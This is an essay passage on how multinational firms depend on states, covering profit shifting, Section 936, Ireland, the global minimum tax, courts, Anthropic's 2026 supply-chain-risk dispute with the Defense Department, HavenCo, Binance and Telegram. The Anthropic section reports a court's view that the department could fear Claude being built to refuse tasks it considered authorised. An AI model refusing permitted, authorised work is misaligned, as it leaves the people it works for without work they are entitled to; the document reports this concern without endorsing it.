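In that model, companies put their capital wherever it earns the most after tax. Suppose machines earn 8 per cent a year before tax in two countries, one with a tax rate of 25 per cent and the other 10 per cent. Owners keep 6 per cent in the first country and 7.2 per cent in the second, so they send new machines to the second. Each extra machine there earns a little less than the one before, while machines in the first country become scarcer and more profitable. Owners stop favouring the second country when the two after-tax returns are equal. If that happens at 6.6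 per cent, machines earn 8.8 per cent before tax in the high-tax country and 7.3 per cent in the low-tax one. Workers in the low-tax country now have more machines, so they produce more and their wages rise.

In 2018, Tørsløv and colleagues rejected this model as an explanation for the worldwide fall in tax rates, and blamed profit shifting instead. In a 2019 version of their paper, they examined why US-owned companies in tax havens are so profitable. In 2015, these companies used 1.4 times as much tangible capital per dollar of wages as US-owned companies elsewhere, but recorded almost four times the return on that capital. Until the late 1970s, the two groups were about the same on both measures.

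Extra machines therefore explain little of the profit in havens. But the figures don't show that factories stayed where they were, because moving a whole factory with its payroll would leave the ratio of capital to wages unchanged. The three economists accept that some capital has moved to low-tax places.

### Moving a contract and moving a factory

A group can move a patent or a brand with a contract between two of its own companies. The work goes on as before, because people in many countries can use the same patent at once. For the same reason, moving a patent to Bermuda does not raise wages there.

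To move a factory, a firm has to stop production, ship or scrap the equipment, pay off one workforce and train another. Much of what it spent on the old factory is a sunk cost, which it can't recover by leaving. If the old factory would sell for 20 and a new one costs 100, the move costs 80, and at a saving of 5 a year the firm needs 16 years to recover the money. Once the old factory wears out, the firm has to pay for a new one wherever it builds, so tax should affect where firms build new plants more than whether they close existing ones.

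Shops and repair teams have to be near their customers, and a factory near its buyers saves on freight and delivers sooner. A small tax haven has few customers, so a factory there would have to export almost everything it made.

Skilled workers and suppliers are another reason to stay. A car factory needs toolmakers, parts makers and engineers nearby, and they need the factory. The carmaker can't order them all to move, and each would lose by moving alone.

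Muller and van Tulder (2005), in *Exploring Patterns of Upstream Internationalization*, also point to pressure from the people and institutions that would lose if production left. Their example is a computer company that closes a chip plant in California and shifts the work to China. Its employees, suppliers and local government have invested in the plant, so they have reason to resist. A retailer that opens shops in China takes nothing from its home region, so it should meet less resistance.

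The researchers tested the idea on 147 companies from the top 200 of the Fortune Global 500, using figures for 2001 and 2002. For each company, they subtracted the share of assets outside the home region from the share of sales outside it. A company with 40 per cent of its sales and 30 per cent of its assets outside its home region would have a gap of 10 percentage points. The gap was larger in companies that spent more on research or traded more between their own affiliates. It was largest in electronics, drugs and chemicals, and cars, the industries where they thought moving production would otherwise be most profitable.

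But the average gap was only about 3 points, similar to the gap in the 2007 figures for the largest multinationals. A gap this small suggests that nearness to customers matters a great deal. Muller and van Tulder also did not measure pressure directly. A drug company might keep its plants at home because its chemists live there, even if nobody would object to a move.

### How a licence can keep a factory at home

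The shoe company from the first section shows how profit shifting affects the decision to move. It makes a profit of 40 in a country that taxes profit at 25 per cent. Suppose its owners could move the factory to the island, which has no profit tax, but freight, training and missing suppliers would add 5 a year to their costs. Suppose also that they could then book all their profit on the island. This second assumption favours moving, because their shops would still earn some of the profit in the large country.

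| | Factory stays | Factory moves |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before tax | 40 | 35 |
| Profit after tax, without the brand licence | 30 | 35 |
| Profit after tax, with the brand licence | 37.5 | 35 |

The owners would gain 5 a year by moving the factory if they had no licence, but with the licence they lose 2.5 a year by moving it, because they have already avoided most of the tax.

Profit shifting can also encourage a firm to build more in a high-tax country. Suárez Serrato (2018), in *Unintended Consequences of Eliminating Tax Havens*, sets out a model of this, building on earlier work by other economists. A firm builds in a country only if the investment earns at least a certain return after tax:

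required return = r − a × (T − t)² ÷ 2

Here r is the return investors could get elsewhere, t is the country's tax rate, and T is the firm's average tax rate across all countries, weighted by its capital in each. The letter a stands for how easily the firm can shift profits, and is zero if it can't shift any.

Suppose a firm with an average tax rate of 15 per cent invests in a country with a rate of 35 per cent. If r is 6 per cent and a is 0.3, the required after-tax return falls from 6 to 5.4 per cent, so the investment has to earn 8.3 per cent before tax instead of 9.2 per cent. A factory that would earn 9 per cent before tax is worth building only if the firm can shift profits.

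If the firm loses its haven, its average tax rate rises towards 35 per cent and the advantage shrinks. The model therefore predicts that closing a haven will reduce investment and jobs in high-tax countries. It also predicts some real investment in havens, because it assumes shifting profits to a haven is cheaper for a firm with more capital there.

### What happened when Congress ended the Puerto Rican tax break

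Section 936 of the US tax code gave US companies a credit that cancelled almost all US tax on what their affiliates earned in Puerto Rico. They could bring the money home at once without paying US tax, whereas other havens only delayed the tax. For a time, a drug company could develop a patent in the United States, deduct the research costs there, and assign the patent to an affiliate in Puerto Rico that paid no tax on the royalties. In 1993, a US government audit put the credit at about USD 25,000 per worker in Puerto Rico, more than the average worker's pay and benefits.

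Congress repealed the credit in 1996 and phased it out over ten years. Suárez Serrato identified 682 US companies that had establishments in Puerto Rico in 1995 and compared them with similar companies that had none there. He attributes any gap that opened between the two groups after the repeal to the repeal, which is reasonable only if the groups would otherwise have developed alike. Their similar trends in investment and employment before the repeal support this assumption.

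The repeal of the US possessions corporation tax credit raised the exposed companies' effective tax rate by 4.65 to 6 percentage points relative to other companies. In *Economic Effects of Repealing the US Possessions Corporation Tax Credit* (2020), Suárez Serrato reports that he and Daniel Garrett found no significant expansion into other havens.

| Exposed companies after the repeal | Change relative to similar companies |
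|---|---|
| Investment worldwide | 10% lower |
| Share of investment outside the United States | 12% higher (from about 43% to 48% of the total) |
| Investment in the United States | 19% to 26% lower |
| US employment by 2006 | 6.7% lower |

The damage also spread to other employers. Suárez Serrato compared counties by how many of their establishments belonged to exposed companies. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure lowered employment growth by 7.2 percentage points. He estimates that a county lost about 3.6 further jobs for every job an exposed company cut.

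The estimates in the table come from Suárez Serrato's December 2019 revision of the paper. The original abstract reported a 38 per cent fall in US investment and a loss of 1.0 million jobs. These larger figures still circulate, and Marginal Revolution's *Is eliminating corporate tax havens such a good idea?* (2018) quotes them.

The results support the model's main prediction. When these companies could no longer shift profits to Puerto Rico so cheaply, they invested less at home and a larger share abroad. But the data generally don't identify the foreign countries, so they can't show that the investment went to those with low taxes. The study is also a working paper about an unusual haven. Puerto Rico has close ties to the United States and is under US federal law, and companies had no good substitute for it. If a company can switch to another haven, Suárez Serrato expects little change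 in its staff or plant.

Companies mostly reduce their plant by not replacing machines as they wear out, so a fall of a quarter in investment doesn't mean that a quarter of the factories left. Suárez Serrato calculates that a company that cuts its investment in industrial machinery by 25.7 per cent has 13.2 per cent less of that machinery after ten years.

Some real activity had also followed the tax break to Puerto Rico. Cole (2024) notes in *Puerto Rican Competitiveness and Pillar Two* that the island has long used low taxes to attract real investment as well as shifted profits. Suárez Serrato, Feliciano and Green found in *US Multinationals in Puerto Rico and the Repeal of Section 936* that the repeal reduced the number of manufacturing establishments there. Yet many companies stayed, and total employment on the island grew until 2006, except during the 2001 recession.

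### How strongly does investment respond to tax?

Many other studies have found that foreign direct investment responds to tax rates. Feld and Heckemeyer (2011), in *FDI and Taxation*, collected 704 estimates and found a median increase in investment of 2.49 per cent for each percentage point cut in the tax rate. At that rate, a ten-point cut would attract about 25 per cent more investment. De Mooij and Ederveen (2001) had earlier reviewed 25 studies and found a higher average response of 3.3 per cent.

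These estimates probably overstate how much plant moves. Foreign direct investment includes buying existing companies and passing money through holding companies, neither of which requires a new factory. Feld and Heckemeyer found larger responses in studies of whole countries than in studies of individual firms. They also found publication bias, so the published estimates are not a fair sample of all results.

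The response is still too large to ignore, but it is consistent with havens' small share of staff and plant because most havens start from a small base. If a country would otherwise have 1 per cent of a group's plant, a response of 25 per cent raises its share to 1.25 per cent. Booked profit isn't limited in this way, because a country doesn't need workers, roads or suppliers to receive a royalty.

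The Section 936 study suggests that jobs respond less than investment does. For each extra percentage point of tax, exposed companies cut their investment by about 1.8 per cent and their US jobs by 1.2 to 1.4 per cent.

### Ireland

Ireland is the best example of a low-tax country that attracted real work as well as profits. Drug companies make medicines there, and US technology companies employ engineers and sales staff. The estimates by Tørsløv and colleagues imply that foreign-owned companies in Ireland paid about USD 14.5 billion in wages in 2015, if the USD 106 billion of shifted profit represents an excess of USD 7.32 per dollar of wages. That would pay about 240,000 people at USD 60,000 each.

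Low taxes probably helped to attract them, but Ireland also has an English-speaking workforce and access to the European Union's market. Bermuda did not tax profits, but Alphabet had almost no staff there. A low tax rate seems to attract real activity mainly where a company could run a factory or a large office anyway.

Profits still grew much faster than payrolls in Ireland. In the early 1970s, companies there made 25 to 30 cents of profit per dollar of wages, about the same as in the United States. By 2015, the figure for all companies in Ireland was USD 2.50. Ireland's recorded GDP grew by 26.3 per cent that year, largely because multinationals moved patents and similar assets there.

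### Rules that demand real activity

Governments have tried to stop profit shifting by requiring companies to have "substance", meaning staff, premises or equipment, where they book their profits. A company can comply by moving its profits back to where it does the work, but it can also move some of the work instead.

There is evidence of the second response in Europe. Many states tax the profits of their companies' foreign affiliates if those affiliates pay very little tax. In 2006, the European Court of Justice ruled in the Cadbury Schweppes case that these rules must exempt affiliates with real activity. A conference paper, *Do Substance Rules Have Substance?*, finds that affected multinationals then set up more companies in low-tax places. A 2016 EU directive extended such rules, with a similar exemption, to more firms. Those firms raised employment but not investment in their low-tax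 affiliates, while employment fell in related companies in high-tax countries, so the jobs seem to have moved within the groups.

The global minimum tax has a similar exemption. If a large multinational pays less than 15 per cent in a country, it owes a top-up tax for the difference. But profit equal to a percentage of the group's payroll and tangible assets there is exempt from the top-up. Devereux, Paraknewitz and Simmler (2023), in *Empirical evidence on the global minimum tax*, estimated from European accounts that this exemption covers 20 to 40 per cent of profits. The minimum rate on all profits is then 9 to 12 per cent rather than 15.

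Schjelderup and Stähler (2023) point out that the allowance lets a company deduct the cost of staff and plant twice, first as an ordinary expense and then again when it calculates the top-up. They conclude that the tax may increase employment and investment in low-tax countries. The EU Tax Observatory (2021) had already objected that such allowances give firms an incentive to move capital and jobs to places with very low taxes.

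The incentive looks small in the shoe example. Suppose the shoe company is large enough to owe the tax, and the allowance is 5 per cent of payroll and tangible assets. With 30 of profit on the island and nobody working there, it owes a top-up of 4.5. If it moves a factory worth 40 and a payroll of 20 to the island, the allowance is 3, which saves 0.45 a year in tax, but producing there costs an extra 5 a year. Overall, the owners keep 33 a year if the factory stays and 30.2 if it moves.

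The allowance matters more to a firm choosing between two sites with similar costs. The minimum tax as a whole may still make low-tax countries less attractive. In Chen and Sun's model (*The Global Minimum Tax, Investment Incentives and Asymmetric Tax Competition*, 2024), it narrows the true difference in tax rates between a large country and a small one. But governments can also compete with tax breaks for real activity. *How the global minimum tax amendments could reshape Europe's tax incentives* (2026) describes a new exception for these tax breaks, which changes how much governments can offer and how they design them.

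### Which activities can move?

Booked profit is the easiest thing to move. Small teams are the next easiest, because a group can hire a few managers or accountants in a haven without building anything. The European evidence suggests that firms do this when the rules reward it.

New plants are harder to move than profits, but tax rates influence real activity most when a firm is still choosing where to build. Existing plants usually stay until they wear out, especially those that rely on nearby researchers and specialised suppliers, and customers don't move in response to a company's taxes.

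A state that raises taxes or adds conditions may therefore see few closures at first, even if firms have begun to build their next factories elsewhere.

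## What do firms need from the courts and governments of large states?

Firms need courts to protect what they own and enforce what others owe them, and sometimes they need a government to bargain for them or bail them out. They can choose which country's law governs many of their dealings without having an office there. But a judgment is worth little until a court with power over the loser's property enforces it, and large firms have most of their property in large economies.

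### What a firm can't make for itself

A company can own things and sign contracts because states treat it as a person separate from its shareholders. States don't treat AI systems this way. Hansmann and Kraakman argued in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000) that one part of this separation, the protection of a company's assets from its shareholders' creditors, could hardly exist without law. If a shareholder of the shoe company goes bankrupt, the shareholder's creditors can take the shares but not the company's machines. To get the same protection by contract, the company would need a waiver from everyone who ever lends money to any of its shareholders.

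Limited liability protects shareholders from the company's creditors. A company could negotiate this protection with its bank, but not with a stranger who is later injured by its product. Cape Industries, the British parent of an asbestos group, benefited from the protection as a shareholder in its US subsidiary. Workers exposed to the group's asbestos in Texas won a judgment against Cape in a US court, but Cape's assets were in England. In 1990 the English Court of Appeal refused to enforce the judgment because a US subsidiary's presence in the United States did not make Cape present there.

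A firm can guard its own factory, but it needs a court or an agency to stop a rival from using its invention. In 2023 the US International Trade Commission barred imports of some Apple Watches because they infringed patents owned by Masimo, a medical device company. Apple then sold watches in the United States with the blood-oxygen feature switched off. US patents have no force in other countries, so a patent owner needs protection in every market that matters to it.

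Contracts depend less on courts. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) described how New York's diamond dealers settled disputes before their own arbitrators and deterred cheating by threatening to ruin a cheat's reputation. This works in a trade where most people know each other. But a bank that lends USD 500 million for ten years to a company on another continent will want a court that can enforce the contract.

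When a firm can't pay its debts, each creditor has a reason to seize what it can before the others do, even if the business is worth more intact. A bankruptcy court can stop all of them at once and bind those who object to the outcome. General Motors filed for bankruptcy in New York on 1 June 2009 and sold its viable business to a new company about 40 days later. It could not have got every creditor's consent in that time.

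### Pistor on English and New York law

Katharina Pistor, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The Code of Capital* (2019) that lawyers turn ordinary assets into capital by giving them legal privileges. For example, a mortgage lender gets paid before other creditors, and a company's assets can't be seized to pay its owners' personal debts. Two people can agree to such privileges between themselves, but only a state can make everyone else respect them.

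Most of the law that global finance uses comes from England and the state of New York, according to Pistor. She argues that one country's law would in principle be enough for global capitalism if other countries recognised and enforced it, so there is no need for a world government or a world legal code.

Her account fits finance best, because banks around the world trade derivatives under a standard contract usually governed by English or New York law. Her account fits factories less well. German law, for example, decides who owns land in Germany, whatever the owner's loan agreement says. A multinational may therefore rely on English law for its loans and on local law for almost everything it has built.

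### Using a state's law without being there

The parties to most commercial contracts worth at least USD 250,000 can choose New York law even if the deal has nothing to do with the state. If the contract is worth at least USD 1 million, they can also agree to have New York's courts hear their disputes.

Firms can avoid the courts at first by agreeing to arbitration, in which private arbitrators decide the dispute. Suppose the shoe company refuses to pay a foreign leather supplier, and their contract calls for English law and arbitration in Singapore. The arbitrators award the supplier 10. If the company still won't pay, the supplier takes the award to a court in the large country, where the factory is.

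That court has to enforce the award if the country has joined the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty with more than 170 members. It can refuse on a few grounds, such as a lack of proper notice or a conflict with public policy, but not because it would have decided the case differently. The supplier can then have the company's bank account frozen or its machines sold. Courts in England or Singapore couldn't have done that, because the company has no assets there.

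A company can also register in one place and raise money in another. Luckin Coffee had its shops in China, its registration in the Cayman Islands and its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in New York. In 2020 it admitted that staff had invented a large part of its sales. It agreed to pay USD 180 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and Nasdaq removed its shares. A Cayman court appointed provisional liquidators to oversee the restructuring of its debts, and they asked a New York bankruptcy court to recognise the Cayman proceedings so that the restructuring would take effect in the United States. Luckin was subject to US law despite its Cayman registration because it had sold shares to US investors.

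### Do firms list in New York to tie their own hands?

John Coffee, also a law professor at Columbia, argued in *The Future as History* (1999) that some foreign firms want strict rules. In a country with weak courts, a controlling shareholder can quietly divert a company's money to themselves. Outside investors know this and pay less for the shares. If the company lists in New York, it has to disclose more, and its managers risk SEC penalties and lawsuits. This is known as the bonding hypothesis because the listing binds the company to its promise to treat investors fairly, which makes the promise more believable.

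Share prices give this idea some support. Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2004), in *Why are foreign firms listed in the U.S. worth more?*, compared foreign companies at the end of 1997. Relative to the cost of their assets, companies with US listings were worth 16.5 per cent more than others from the same country, and those listed on the major US exchanges were worth 37 per cent more. The difference may exist because better companies were more likely to list, although the researchers tried to allow for this.

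Cleaner evidence comes from a 2007 SEC rule change that made it easier for foreign companies to leave the US market and its disclosure rules. *Escape from New York* (Fernandes, Lel and Miller, 2010) found that share prices fell for companies from countries with weak disclosure and governance, as we would expect if investors valued the US rules.

But US authorities have often failed to enforce those rules against foreign firms. Siegel (2005), in *Can foreign firms bond themselves effectively by renting U.S. securities laws?*, found that some Mexican insiders took assets from US-listed companies and went unpunished. Companies that kept a clean record through a downturn later got better access to finance, which suggests that reputation mattered more than fear of US courts.

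A 2010 Supreme Court ruling provided another test of the bonding hypothesis. The Court ruled that investors who bought shares on foreign exchanges could not sue under the main US securities fraud law. This reduced the legal risk for foreign firms with US listings, so the hypothesis predicts that their share prices should have fallen. *What makes the bonding stick?* (Licht and colleagues, 2018) found that prices rose or did not clearly change.

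Investors seem to value a US listing, but the case that they value the threat of a lawsuit is weaker. A firm may list in New York to reach the large number of investors and analysts there, which is at least as hard to find elsewhere as strict rules are.

### Moving a charter from Delaware to Texas

About two thirds of the companies in the Fortune 500, the list of the largest US firms by revenue, are registered in Delaware, though most do little business there. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled a pay package for Elon Musk that Tesla had valued at up to USD 56 billion. The next month, Musk's rocket company SpaceX moved its charter, the document that creates a company under a state's law, to Texas, and Tesla followed in June. Dropbox and Roblox later moved theirs to Nevada, and Coinbase chose Texas. Dozens of listed companies have proposed such moves since 2024, but far more have stayed.

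Delaware took the threat seriously because fees and taxes from companies registered there provide roughly a quarter or more of its revenue. In March 2025 it changed its law to make it harder for shareholders to challenge deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. Most such deals are now protected in court if either a committee of independent directors approves them or the other shareholders vote for them. The law also limits which internal records shareholders can demand to see. Supporters wanted more predictable rules, while critics said it took protection away from small shareholders.

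The episode shows that a charter ties a company only weakly to a state. Delaware lost Tesla and changed its law to keep other companies. But a charter mainly determines which state's law governs relations among a company's directors, managers and shareholders. Patent, bankruptcy and securities fraud laws are federal, so the same ones apply to Tesla in Texas as in Delaware.

The case that had annoyed Musk stayed in Delaware's courts even after Tesla moved. In December 2025, a year and a half later, the Delaware Supreme Court decided the appeal and restored his pay.

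### Which government speaks for a company?

A firm in trouble abroad may want a government to take up its case, a practice called diplomatic protection. The leading case concerns Barcelona Traction, a company registered in Canada in 1911 that supplied electricity in Catalonia. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and its Spanish business later went to a new owner. Belgium sued Spain at the International Court of Justice, claiming that Belgians owned most of the shares.

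In 1970 the court ruled that Belgium had no right to bring the claim. The injury was to the company, so the right to protect it belonged to Canada, where it was incorporated and had its registered office. Canada had intervened for a time and then stopped, but the court held that a state may decide for itself whether to help. The court said an exception might apply if the company no longer existed, and that shareholders could still complain about breaches of their own rights, such as the right to a dividend.

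Under the ruling, where a company is registered matters a great deal. A company with its managers in Brussels, its customers in Spain and its registration in Canada had to rely on Canada, which had less reason to defend it than Belgium did. A firm that moves its registration to a small tax haven also risks relying on a government with less reason to defend it, and that government has less influence than Canada's.

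Investment treaties have since reduced the problem, because many of them let shareholders as well as companies bring their own claims. But firms can't always gain a treaty's protection by moving ownership to another country. Philip Morris moved ownership of its Australian business to a Hong Kong affiliate in 2011, as Australia was preparing to require plain cigarette packets, and then claimed under a treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. In 2015 the arbitrators refused to hear the case, calling the claim an abuse of rights because the company had restructured when it could already foresee the dispute.

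No treaty gives a firm a right to be rescued, and only some governments can afford a large rescue. The US Treasury put about USD 50 billion into General Motors in 2008 and 2009. The Canadian and Ontario governments also contributed, so a host state may help if enough jobs are at stake. Iceland could not rescue its three largest banks in 2008 because their combined assets were close to ten times its GDP. It let them fail and protected domestic deposits. A small state that is attractive for booking profits may therefore be unable to rescue a firm based there in a crisis.

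### Anthropic against its own home state

A large and powerful home state did not protect Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude, when the company and the government came into dispute in 2026. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to USD 200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

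On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused two days later.

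On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would be labeled a supply chain risk, and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with it. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received the label before.

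Hegseth went further than a customer who stops buying, because he was also telling other companies whom they could buy from. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. By its own estimate, the full set of measures would cost the company 50 to 100 per cent of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. The government did not rebut this estimate in court.

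The government later described the ban more narrowly. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the court that defence contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the department had relied on two different laws.

| | California case | Washington case |
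|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| What Anthropic challenged | The label under a 2010 defence procurement law, and the orders by Trump and Hegseth | The label under a 2018 supply chain law |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the department, by two votes to one |

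In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the 2010 law did not allow Hegseth to ban contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The department had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department was running it.

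But Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The Washington court was more willing to defer to the department from the start. In April it refused to suspend the label, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military supplies during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the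 2018 law did not require a bad motive.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The two rulings partly concern different risks. Lin's finding that Anthropic can't change a model after delivery doesn't rule out the company building in a refusal beforehand. But the department tests each model before using it, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. The majority's reasoning could therefore apply to any AI company that trains its models to refuse some requests. Anthropic has made a broader form of this objection, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands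 (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

Anthropic depended on the US government as a customer and on US courts to protect it from the government, and the courts granted only part of what it asked for. After the September ruling, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude.

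On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expects it to agree to the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

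## What happened to firms that claimed to have no home country?

Firms that claimed to have no home country still needed suppliers, customers and managers, and some government had power over each. HavenCo kept its computers on a platform in the North Sea and failed before any government tried to close it. Binance said it had no headquarters, and Telegram moved from country to country. Both grew very large before prosecutors charged the men who ran them.

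### HavenCo and its platform in the North Sea

In the 1960s Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, occupied a disused British anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the English coast and declared it the Principality of Sealand. A British court acquitted him of firearms offences in 1968 because the platform was outside British territorial waters, which then ended three miles from the shore. Britain extended its territorial waters to twelve miles in 1987, and it does not regard Sealand as a state.

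*Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann 2012) describes a business that two programmers, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, started on Sealand. They wanted to build a data haven, a place with fast computers and few rules about what people could store on them. Hastings had already tried Anguilla, but pornography and gambling were illegal there, and a court could shut a company down. On Sealand, they expected the Bates family to give them the laws they needed.

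HavenCo launched in 2000 and promised to keep its customers' data out of reach of foreign courts. It banned spam, hacking and child pornography but allowed almost everything else. The founders talked of armed guards and nitrogen-filled machine rooms that nobody could enter without breathing equipment. They predicted revenue could reach USD 65 million by the end of the third year.

In fact there was no nitrogen, and the rooms never filled with servers. The fibre-optic cable to England was late, and then the company providing the connection went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, causing a two-month outage. HavenCo substituted a satellite link about as fast as a good home connection. Attackers could knock customers offline for days by flooding it with traffic.

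HavenCo had only about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. Lackey estimated that hosting a server on Sealand cost ten times as much as on land. A gambling site that wanted to take payments in a country also had to set up a company there, and then usually rented servers there.

Sealand also protected data less well than HavenCo claimed. Suppose a company moves its email to Sealand so that it can tell a court it doesn't have the messages. The court can still order the company to fetch them, and can jail managers who refuse. To be safe, the company would have to move its managers and its business to Sealand as well, but the platform has little room for them, at 120 feet by 50.

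HavenCo's relationship with its landlords, the Bates family, then broke down. It had promised them large payments because it expected quick profits. In 2002 the family turned down a customer who wanted to stream films, because they feared the United States would put pressure on Britain, and Britain on Sealand. That November they offered to take over the company and pay its debts. Lackey says they broke the agreement within days, shut him out and kept his personal computers. Michael Bates, Roy's son, disputes this and says he also put a lot of work into HavenCo for almost no return. Sealand's representative told the press that Lackey had no valid visa to come back.

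The new management banned copyright infringement, and in 2008 the HavenCo website went offline.

### Governing through intermediaries

In *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu used HavenCo to argue that a state often can't reach a foreign website but can reach the companies that connect the website to people in its territory. It can order internet providers to block the site, banks to refuse payments to it and search engines to stop listing it. Some users will get around these measures, but the law can still have an effect.

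In 2002, under pressure from New York's attorney general, Citibank agreed to block online gambling payments on its credit cards. The bank could do this wherever a casino kept its servers, so moving them to Sealand would not have helped the casino.

Grimmelmann accepts the argument but considers it incomplete. He concludes that HavenCo failed from too little law rather than too much. HavenCo rejected other countries' laws, yet it needed international law to protect Sealand from Britain, and Sealand's law to protect HavenCo from the Bates family. When the family took over, Lackey had no independent court on the platform to turn to.

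This explains how Lackey lost control of the company better than it explains why the company failed. HavenCo already had slow internet connections, high prices and few customers, and an honest landlord would not have fixed any of these. Its ties to suppliers and customers mattered most. But no state ever tried to shut HavenCo down, so its failure doesn't show that a state could have shut down a richer company with better connections.

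### Binance

Changpeng Zhao founded Binance in China in 2017, and it became the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. China banned such exchanges within months, and Binance moved to Japan. After a warning from Japan's regulator, Binance announced a move to Malta, but in 2020 Malta's regulator said it had never licensed the company. Zhao said that year that Binance's office was wherever he sat. The company did have a legal address, since Binance Holdings Limited was registered in the Cayman Islands.

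Binance's customers were easier to locate than its headquarters. In 2019 it said it would stop serving Americans, who could use a separate company called Binance.US. According to US prosecutors, an internal report from September 2020 showed that 16 per cent of its registered users were in the United States, more than in any other country. The next month's report labelled the United States "UNKWN". Prosecutors also said that Binance had helped some of its most valuable American customers hide where they were.

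Serving these customers brought Binance under US law even though it had no office in the country. A foreign company that transmits money for enough people in the United States has to register and check for money laundering. The Justice Department's *United States v. Changpeng Zhao* accuses Binance of deliberately putting growth, market share and profits ahead of compliance.

On 21 November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to breaking laws on money laundering, money transmission and sanctions. Bloomberg Law's *Binance Pleads Guilty, Loses CZ, Pays Fines to End Legal Woes* (2023) reports that the exchange agreed to pay USD 4.3 billion in a settlement that let it keep operating. Its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty in Seattle, agreed to a USD 50 million fine and stepped down. Binance also accepted an independent monitor, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

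Zhao could have stayed in the United Arab Emirates, where he lived and which had no extradition treaty with the United States. But he would have risked arrest in many other countries, and banks and business partners might have abandoned an exchange under indictment. After he went to Seattle, a judge refused to let him go home before his sentencing. He served four months in prison in 2024, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

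Binance's settlement required the exchange to leave the United States completely, so it can't have settled to keep its American customers. Its past business there had given US courts a case against it, which was hard to ignore because it threatened the firm's executives and its business elsewhere. A state can therefore use a firm's past business in its market against it, even after the firm has agreed to leave.

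Binance survived losing those customers. It reported about 170 million registered users at the end of 2023 and more than 300 million by early 2026, according to The National's *Historic progress in cryptocurrency and blockchain* (2026), a promotional article. Registered users include people who no longer trade, so the figures probably overstate the growth. Still, they suggest that a firm of this kind can do without legal access to the United States.

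Binance now has a regulated base. In December 2025 the regulator of ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, licensed Binance's global platform, and three local companies have operated it under the regulator's rules since 5 January 2026. Richard Teng, who succeeded Zhao, used to run that regulator. *Binance gets preliminary approval to establish Asia hub in Bhutan* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that Binance had also won approval in principle for regulated operations in Bhutan.

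Neither place has many customers. Binance chose them because it needed a state that would license it, and a small one was enough. It also used its home court after thieves stole cryptocurrency from it in October 2026. According to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi court grants Binance $6.5-billion freezing order to recover stolen assets* (2026), some other exchanges would not return frozen assets without formal legal authority, which Binance sought from ADGM's courts.

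### Telegram and Pavel Durov

Pavel Durov and his brother Nikolai launched the messaging service Telegram in 2013. Pavel left Russia the next year after losing control of VKontakte, the social network he had founded. Telegram's developers tried Berlin, London and Singapore before settling in Dubai in 2017. Telegram said on its website that they were happy there but ready to move again if the local rules changed.

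US authorities could still reach Telegram's money after it moved. In 2018 it raised USD 1.7 billion from investors, some of them American, to build a cryptocurrency. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued, and in 2020 a New York judge stopped Telegram from issuing the coins, even to foreign buyers. Telegram abandoned the project, agreed to return more than USD 1.2 billion and paid a penalty of USD 18.5 million.

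Russia had less success against the messaging service itself. In 2018 it ordered internet providers to block Telegram, which had refused to hand over encryption keys. Telegram switched to internet addresses belonging to Amazon and Google, and Russia blocked millions of these, disrupting shops and banks that used the same cloud services. Many Russians could still open Telegram, and the government lifted the ban in 2020. Russia could use the intermediaries that Goldsmith and Wu describe, but doing so hurt too many other businesses.

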